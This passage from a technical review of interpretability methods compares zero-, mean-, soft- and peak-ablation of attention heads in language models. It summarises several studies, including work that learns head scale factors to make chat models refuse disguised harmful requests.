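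They fitted scaling and steering to GPT-2 small with many combinations of margin and penalties. For each pair of aims, they kept the results that no other result beat on both. About half of the results kept for effectiveness and faithfulness came from each method, but about 85% of those kept for effectiveness and minimality came from scaling. Part of that advantage comes from measuring minimality as the number of learned values that differ noticeably from zero. Steering a single location in GPT-2 small can add 768 to that count, while scaling it adds one.

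Scaling generalized worse than steering at the one setting with reported generalization results. On new questions about capitals, the average shortfall in effectiveness was 1.57 logits for scaling and 0.12 for steering, where 0 means that the intervention always produced the intended preference. With a differently worded template, the shortfalls were 2.66 and 2.16. Computing each scale factor from the activation itself, instead of using fixed factors, reduced scaling's shortfall to 0.30 on the new questions and 2.10 with the different template.

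The sizes of activations may still be easier to interpret than their directions. When Stoehr and colleagues fitted steering vectors to the same prompt five times, the directions differed each time, but the changes in length were more consistent. In a smaller test on individual heads at the last token, the learned factors also identified heads similar to those in Ortu and colleagues' analysis of false statements.

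However, a larger margin, longer training or a weaker penalty moves the factors further from 1. Stoehr and colleagues' factors can therefore show which locations changed most within one fit, but a factor of 0.7 in one experiment isn't comparable with 0.7 in another.

### Replacing the penalty with a budget

Choosing $\lambda$ also takes many runs, because each value gives a circuit of a different size. In Matryoshka attribution, Arora and colleagues replace the penalty with a budget $k$, the total amount of gate the model may keep open. Every component has a learned score $S_i$, and its gate is

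$$\alpha_i = \sigma(S_i + c_k),$$

where $c_k$ is the shift that makes the gates sum to $k$. For scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1.5, the shift is 0 and the gates are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12.

Each training step draws a random budget and a pair of prompts. The soft interchange intervention uses $\alpha_i$ as the scale factor and each component's value on the partner prompt as the baseline. Gradient descent raises the scores of components that most help preserve the original answer. A larger budget raises every gate, so the components kept at a small budget are also kept at any larger one.

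The result is a ranking, and the final test uses gates of exactly 0 or 1. There is therefore no need to interpret intermediate gates, which only make training possible.

All scores start at zero, so at the first step every gate has the same value $t$. Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent and many components, the expected first update depends on

$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha_i}\bigg|_{\text{all gates}=t}dt,$$

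compared with its average over components. This is integrated gradients with most weight on half-strength interventions. Later steps depart from it because the gates are no longer equal.

On *MIB*'s public leaderboard, the version that ranks connections averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so it can exceed 1 when faithfulness exceeds 100%. The score also depends on the training loss. Across ten tasks, it averaged 1.67 when training on logit difference and 0.98 when training on KL divergence. A second measure, which rewards small circuits that keep the right answer, was 0.52 for both.

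Arora and colleagues then repeated the training and evaluation with zeros in place of the partner prompt's values, which turns the intervention into soft ablation, $\alpha_i h$. Matryoshka attribution still performed well, but gradient methods that had done well under interchange did much worse. AttnLRP, which changes the rules for passing gradients through a transformer, now clearly beat Expected Gradients, which averages ordinary gradients at random points between two inputs.

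A method's success at finding important components therefore depends on what replaces them. Under interchange, a fully altered model gives the partner's answer, so its accuracy on the original answer is close to zero. Under zeroing, it has no information about either answer and is right about half the time. This is Li and Janson's distinction between spoofing and deletion. The experiment can't show whether the gradient estimates became less accurate or different components became important. It may also reveal little about heads, because in the interchange tests the weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly on MLPs.

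Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, one of the three IOI name movers, is an exception. Matryoshka attribution and other learned masks ranked it highly, while interchanging single components and integrated gradients ranked it among the lowest. Self-repair is a likely reason, since other heads can compensate for one missing name mover, but not as easily when a mask weakens many heads together. AttnLRP also ranked the head highly, though, so learning the gates jointly isn't the only way to detect it.

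### Learned scaling as a safeguard

Other researchers fit scale factors to change a model's behavior permanently. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to make chat models refuse a class of disguised harmful requests that the models had been answering. They used circuit analysis to find heads involved in the failure, then learned a separate factor for every dimension of each head's output, training only these factors to make the model refuse. For comparison, they also zeroed the same heads.

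| Model | Harmful requests answered: intact | Zeroed | Scaled | Harmless requests refused: intact | Zeroed | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 29 | 13 | 28.9 | 34.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 41 | 37 | 12.9 | 14.6 | 42.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 | 34 | 26 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 | 22 | 17 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 48.8 |

In every model, scaling prevented more harmful answers than zeroing did, but it had larger side effects. It more than doubled wrong refusals in Llama and more than tripled them in Qwen. In Gemma it cut the MMLU score from 72.2 to 50.3, while zeroing left it at 71.5.

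The effect of zeroing these heads, 4 to 13 points, is a better guide to how much they normally contribute to the failure than the larger benefit from the learned factors. Training selected those factors because they produce refusals, and a head that normally plays no part in refusing could still help if strengthening part of its output happens to favor a refusal. Separate factors for each dimension can also change the direction of the output, creating a signal that the head doesn't normally write. Self-repair may, however, reduce the measured effect of zeroing.

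Park and colleagues fine-tune the model's weights on refusals while the scale factors are in place, then remove the factors to produce the finished safeguard. The resulting models answered 8 to 19% of the harmful requests and their MMLU scores were back near the original level, but they refused 67 to 88% of the harmless requests. Because the lasting change is in the weights, these last results aren't evidence about scaling alone.

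The AttentionSwitch method (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, 2026) keeps the scale factors it learns. It leaves the model's weights frozen and multiplies each selected head's output by one positive number per token. That number depends on the head's query, so it varies with the text, and it can be above or below 1. The scaling applies only while the model processes the prompt. Training determines the heads and the factors together, using equal numbers of harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with the model's usual answers.

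Using one factor per head led to fewer wrong refusals than using one per dimension. Across five models, 1,250 harmless prompts that sounded harmful drew 126 refusals (10.08%) with one factor per head and 159 (12.72%) with one per dimension. Without scaling, the models refused 108. Refusal rates for harmful requests were almost equal, at 96.57% with one factor per head and 96.21% with one per dimension. The difference in wrong refusals is modest, but the single factor did better in all five models. A likely reason is that it can only strengthen or weaken a head's existing signal, which leaves less room to fit peculiarities of the 30 training examples.

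Scaling 20 to 30% of the heads worked best. Averaged over three sizes of training set, the models refused 98.11% of harmful requests with 20% of heads scaled and 81.70% with 1%. With the smallest training set, they refused 92.26% with every head scaled and 96.58% with a selected 20% scaled.

Obidov and colleagues also tested fixed factors, and tested choosing the heads before fitting the factors. The first row of the table averages their results for the five unmodified models.

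| Choice of heads | Factors | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests wrongly refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | None | 71.21 | 8.64 |
| Before the factors | Fixed | 80.78 | 10.96 |
| With the factors | Fixed | 82.87 | 11.36 |
| Before the factors | Vary with the query | 92.65 | 14.40 |
| With the factors | Vary with the query | 96.58 | 10.08 |

Choosing heads and factors together raised refusals of harmful requests by 2 to 4 points, so the best heads to scale depend somewhat on how strongly they can be scaled. Letting the factors vary made a much bigger difference, as fixed factors achieved less than half of the full improvement over the unmodified models. This suggests that a head's useful strength changes from one prompt or token to another. A single fitted $s$ averages over those differences, so it can be close to 1 even for a head that should be weaker on some inputs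 and stronger on others.

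## Zero- and mean-ablation at the level of whole tasks

On the IOI task, researchers can compare an ablation's results with a circuit they already roughly understand. They can't do this for benchmarks such as exam questions and word problems, because nobody knows for certain which heads a model needs for them. Researchers can still zero-ablate and mean-ablate the same heads and see whether the conclusions match. A match makes it less likely that the result depends on the replacement value, though both methods could be misleading in the same way.

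### Five heads for mathematics

The two methods agree closely on a group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for small sets of heads that a model needs for one skill. To avoid testing all 1,024 heads separately, they zeroed about 20 heads at a time in 100 different combinations. After each run they recorded accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and then fitted

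$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j + \text{noise}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if that run zeroed head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of zeroing head $j$. A penalty sets most of the $x_j$ to zero, and the method selects the five heads with the most negative values. It assumes that the effects of different heads roughly add up, which self-repair can violate.

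Bair and colleagues then ablated the five heads together, once with zero-ablation and once with mean-ablation. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation over four random samples of the data. "General" is the average of four benchmarks unrelated to mathematics.

| Replacement | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
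| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

Mean-ablation caused 89% as much damage as zero-ablation on GSM8K and 92% as much on arithmetic. Both methods lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to near 40%, which is well above the range where the floor effect that Huang warns about would occur. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about 6 points.

Zeroing has a slightly larger effect, perhaps because it removes the head's mean output, but the difference is small compared with the variation between samples. The search also selected heads that do damage when zeroed, which biases the comparison toward a larger effect from zeroing.

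The methods may agree because of what these heads do. Two of the five account for most of the loss, and earlier work on arithmetic had already identified both. One tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Their outputs presumably change with the problem, so an average over many problems contains little information about the numbers in any one of them. Replacing the outputs with either zero or the mean removes that information.

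Bair and colleagues compared the two methods only on the five mathematics heads. The methods seem most likely to differ on the "universal" heads they also found, mostly in the first two layers, which affect many tasks at once. Zeroing one of these in Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points and general scores by 37.9, and the model often repeated a single sentence or gave the same program whatever the question. This looks more like losing something required for every input than losing information about one problem. If so, mean-ablation would do much less damage.

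Soft ablation could show how strong the output of the two number-reading heads has to be. Since the constant part of the output seems to matter little here, a drop in accuracy at $s = 0.5$ would probably come from a weaker signal about the numbers. The same drop would be much harder to interpret for a universal head. Both predictions are inferences rather than experimental results.

### Whole circuits under both methods

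*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the methods on much larger sets of components. It covered six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, the researchers used gradients to score every head and MLP and kept the top 10%, or about 24 to 119 components depending on the model. A task's circuit includes every component they kept for at least half of the task's examples.

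The researchers first zero-ablated each circuit, then repeated the experiment with mean-ablation. They computed the means from altered versions of the task's inputs, with a separate average for each token position. They also ran these experiments on circuits made of individual MLP neurons, and scored components with both integrated gradients (IG) and relevance patching (RelP), which changes the rules for passing gradients backward.

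| Circuit | Correlation of accuracy drops | Necessity: zero | Necessity: mean | Specificity gap: zero | Specificity gap: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, IG | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, IG | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Necessity is how much more accuracy is lost by removing a circuit than by removing a random set of components of the same size and mix, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy, in percentage points, a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. Each correlation covers 180 combinations of model, tested task and ablated circuit.

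The main conclusions hold under both zero-ablation and mean-ablation. Circuits of heads and MLPs are about equally necessary under either method, and removing one task's circuit hurts performance on other tasks almost as much as on its own. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, and slightly more so under mean-ablation.

This is good evidence that those conclusions don't depend on zeroing, but it is weaker evidence about attention heads, because MLPs make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Relevance patching selects more heads, but its circuits are barely more necessary than random sets, so the effect to compare is smaller.

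A high correlation can also come from severe damage. Removing several MLPs at once may push accuracy close to its minimum whatever replaces them, while removing an unimportant set leaves it near its maximum. The two methods would then agree at both extremes but could still disagree about components in between. Shrinking each circuit to 75% or 50% might help by keeping accuracy away from its minimum on more tasks. The researchers didn't test this, and the result would still combine the effects of heads and MLPs unless they scaled the two separately.

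### A learned feature that responds only to zeroing

In a 2026 forum report, an independent researcher found a case where the two methods gave opposite results. The researcher measured the strength of a learned feature inside Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, rather than a benchmark score.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

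$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k\,d_k.$$

Each $d_k$ is a direction, and $f_k$ is how strongly feature $k$ is active. In this experiment, the autoencoder had about 16,000 features for the residual stream after one layer, and at most 100 could be active on a token. Researchers often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

One feature was active on the second occurrence of a word or phrase. The researcher gave the model 2,000 artificial sequences in which the token pair A B appears and then A appears again, so the model should predict B. The researcher then ablated the heads in the same layer one at a time.

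| Head | Change in the feature, zero-ablation | Change in the feature, mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 appears to drive the feature based on the zeroing results alone, but mean-ablating a head never lowers it. Ablating head 6 with either method lowered a second feature, which is active in parallel or repeated phrasing, by about 30%, so the two methods sometimes agree, even within one layer.

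The researcher suggests that zeroing disrupts the model because no head outputs exactly zero in normal use. That is possible, but the measurement may explain much of the difference between zero- and mean-ablation. Suppose the feature depends directly on the head's output $h$, which has mean $\mu$, and that the feature's strength is $c + w\cdot h$ whenever it is active. Zeroing the head then lowers the feature's average strength by $w\cdot\mu$, while replacing $h$ with $\mu$ leaves the average unchanged, even if the head had supplied nearly all of the feature's strength.

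For example, suppose the head adds 5 to the feature on half the inputs and 3 on the rest, while other components always add 2. The feature then averages 6. Zeroing the head lowers the average to 2, a fall of 67%. Mean-ablation sets the feature to 6 on every input, so the average doesn't change, although the head no longer distinguishes between the inputs.

Zero-ablation and mean-ablation can both weaken a feature that is active only on some inputs. If the other components contribute −4 instead of 2, and the feature can't go below zero, its strength is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. Either method then reduces it to 0 on every input. The second feature in Gemma may have behaved more like this, though the reported percentages aren't enough to confirm it.

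This explanation assumes that the percentages are changes in average strength and that the means were computed over the same inputs and positions as the measurement. The sequences were the same, but the published code inserts one vector at every position, so the match may not have been exact. The layer's MLP also sits between the head and the feature and could add its own effects.

The 7% increase is weak evidence that head 3 doesn't drive the feature, because all 2,000 sequences contain a repetition. Head 3's average output over them may still carry the signal that a token has occurred before. Averaging over similar sequences without a repetition would be a better test. If the feature's activation then fell, head 3 would be supplying that signal.

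The researcher is cautious about the result because it covers only one layer of one model, uses artificial sequences and doesn't include resample-ablation. Retraining the autoencoder twice produced a similar feature each time, but the effect sizes come from a single run.

Soft ablation alone probably wouldn't settle the question. In the first example, halving the head's output lowers the feature from 6 to 4, which is half the drop from zeroing, because it removes half of the constant. This would seem to support the zeroing result but would have the same main weakness. A more useful experiment would shrink the head's output toward zero and toward a mean from sequences without repetition, and compare the feature's strength on repeated and unrepeated text at each scaling factor.

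### Two groups of heads with the same loss

A sensible mean is hard to construct for some tasks. *Thinking Sparks!* studies models that write long solutions to mathematics problems, where the text at a given position may be a definition in one solution and a correction in another. The prompts also vary in length and subject. This is one reason the paper uses zero-ablation.

They also report a pilot with mean-ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger model's reasoning. They ablated five heads from the circuit that appeared with this training and, separately, a matched set from the original model's circuit. Each ablation lowered accuracy on AMC competition problems from about 60% to about 50%. They took this as another reason to prefer zero-ablation, since mean-ablation hardly distinguished the two sets.

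In their main experiments, they zeroed 5 to 10 heads from each kind of group in the same model. They also zeroed heads from a circuit for trivia questions.

| Heads zeroed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning circuit | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Original model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

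GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. On AMC, zeroing the original model's heads lowered the score by 13.2 points, and zeroing the reasoning heads lowered it by 7.2. But AMC has only 83 problems here, so the gap between the two groups is five problems. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of nearly 8 points from chance alone, so zeroing doesn't clearly distinguish the groups on AMC either.

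Even a reliable gap wouldn't show that zeroing is the better method. If both groups contribute equally useful information about the problem, a method meant to measure that information should produce equal losses. Zeroing could still produce different losses because one group has a larger constant output, or because later layers depend more on that constant output.

The mean may equally have been a poor replacement. An average over unrelated stages of many solutions could disrupt the model by a similar amount whichever heads it replaces. Mean-ablating five random heads would help separate these explanations. The pilot would be weak evidence that either group matters if accuracy again fell to about 50%, and stronger evidence that both do if accuracy didn't change. Mean-ablating the trivia heads would be another useful test, since zeroing them reduced every score to zero.

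Without these controls, the pilot does not support the claim that mean-ablation is generally flawed or that the two groups are equally important. It does show that a mean can be difficult to use on open-ended text. That is a practical reason to use zero-ablation, but it is not evidence that zero-ablation measures importance more accurately.

### Halving and zeroing the same heads

*Thinking Sparks!* also applied soft ablation to Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers selected heads that appeared in the model's circuit only when reasoning was off, then either halved or zeroed those heads' outputs in that mode.

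| Intervention | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| Halved ($s=0.5$) | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |
| Zeroed ($s=0$) | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |

MATH is the only benchmark where the score at $s = 0.5$ lies between the scores with the heads intact and with them removed, as it would on every benchmark if the effects grew steadily as the heads became weaker. On AMC, halving the heads' outputs lowered the score by 10.8 points, and removing the heads lowered it by 6.0. On AIME 2024, halving lowered the score, while removal raised it.

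These differences amount to only a few problems. On AIME 2024, the halved model solved three fewer than the intact model, and the zeroed model solved two more. But when the researchers drew up to 64 answers per problem, the halved model was still consistently less likely to find a correct answer within a given number of attempts, which makes chance alone a less convincing explanation for the result on that benchmark.

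Heads at half strength may therefore disrupt later layers more than absent heads do, in which case performance would fall and then rise again as $s$ goes from 1 to 0. Also shrinking the heads toward their mean would help to show whether the drop at $s = 0.5$ comes from reducing the constant part of their output. In the pilot on the smaller model, intermediate factors could show whether the two groups begin to differ before either is fully removed, but this would require many more problems or repeated answers.

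### The most common value as a baseline

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose peak ablation, which replaces an activation with its most common value instead of zero or the mean. They divide the activation's range into narrow bins, count how often it falls into each one, and use the midpoint of the fullest bin.

They suggest that an activation has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant and moves away from it when something relevant appears. On this view, replacing the activation with any constant removes the same information, but using the default value should disturb later layers least.

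The peak and the mean can differ considerably. In the earlier example of an output that is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, the peak is 0, so peak ablation has the same advantage over mean-ablation as zero-ablation does.

Pochinkov and colleagues tested the method on the entries of the heads' vectors before the output projection. They chose entries at random from the whole model, ablated them in steps of 10%, and repeated this with three random seeds. The table shows the loss with half the entries ablated. RoBERTa fills in missing words, ViT classifies images, and the other two models predict the next token. The last column gives the result for the least harmful of the resampling methods, which took values from random or generated inputs.

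| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 4.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 4.52 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.33 | 7.85 |
| ViT Base | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 3.22 |

Of the three constants, the peak did the least damage in the three language models and zero did the most. Peak ablation added 21% to 27% less loss than zeroing. In ViT, the three constants gave almost the same result, and the differences between them were smaller than the variation between random seeds. With 90% of entries ablated, the order in RoBERTa reversed, so zero did the least damage of the three and the peak did the most. Resampling from random tokens did less damage than any of the constants.

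The small differences between constants make sense because most of the activations were distributed symmetrically around zero, so their peak and mean were both close to zero. A minority had other shapes, including two separate peaks, and the choice of constant matters more for those.

The experiment can't show which method best measures a head's importance, because it removes random entries from many heads at once and scores each constant by how well it preserves performance. By that standard, a jointly optimized constant should do at least as well as the others, although finding one takes more compute.

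Like averaging, choosing each entry's peak separately can produce a vector that the head never writes. Suppose a head writes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ equally often. Each entry is usually 0, so the peak vector is $(0,0,0)$, which the head never writes.

The peak could also serve as the baseline $b$ for soft ablation, giving $b + s(h-b)$. For a head that is usually inactive but has a nonzero resting output, this would weaken the signal on the few relevant inputs and leave the output on other inputs almost unchanged. Pochinkov and colleagues tested only complete replacement, so it is unknown whether this baseline would make sweeps over $s$ easier to interpret.

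### When the methods agree

Zero- and mean-ablation both remove the part of the output that varies with the input, and differ only in whether they keep the constant $\mu$. If $L(a)$ is the loss with the head's output fixed at $a$, then for a small mean

$$L(0) - L(\mu) \approx -\,\mu\cdot\nabla_a L(a)\Big|_{a=\mu}.$$

Zero- and mean-ablation give similar results if $\mu$ is close to zero, or if moving the output along $\mu$ hardly affects the loss. A large mean therefore doesn't guarantee different results, because later components may not respond to it. Even a small mean can make the results differ if it lies in a direction to which later components are very sensitive, or if it keeps a later unit just above its threshold.

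Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, provide some evidence that the size of the mean matters. They studied individual entries of the residual stream in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of entries that responded most differently to correct and incorrect sentences. Zeroing these entries lowered the models' accuracy at preferring the correct sentences by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random entries.

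In models where the means of the residual stream's entries were near zero, the accuracy drops under zero- and mean-ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often not zero. The algebra predicts this pattern, but only these two models have larger means, and they differ from the others in many other ways. Each entry also combines the outputs of many components, so the pattern may not hold for single heads.

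The number of ablated heads should also matter, because their mean outputs add up. Zeroing five heads with small means may have little effect, but zeroing hundreds of them could remove something the model needs. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little training data, partly tests this by repeating its mean-ablation experiments with zeros. Zeroing the selected heads still reduced accuracy, but keeping only those heads and zeroing all the others gave more varied results.

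In one 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set of heads retained 43.9% of the full model's accuracy when every other head was zeroed, but zeroing only that set reduced accuracy by just 3.8%. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* suggests that other heads can perform the same function, or that zeroing the rest also removes heads that interfere. Zeroing also removes the constant part of each head's output, which could add to the variation, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

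A researcher can measure both conditions before choosing a method. Comparing the length of $\mu$ with the typical length of $v$ shows how much of the output is constant. Setting the output to $h - \mu$ removes that constant and leaves $v$ intact, which tests whether the score depends on it. This separates the two parts more directly than soft ablation, which shrinks both. If the score hardly changes, a later fall under soft ablation is more likely to come from shrinking $v$, though the two parts could still interact.

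The direct comparisons of zero- and mean-ablation covered here all use open models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Bair and colleagues found that zeroing a task's top five heads generally did more damage in larger models, which they attribute to greater specialization. If specialized heads mostly write information that changes with the input, the two methods might agree more often as models grow. But this is a guess, because they compared the two methods in only one model.
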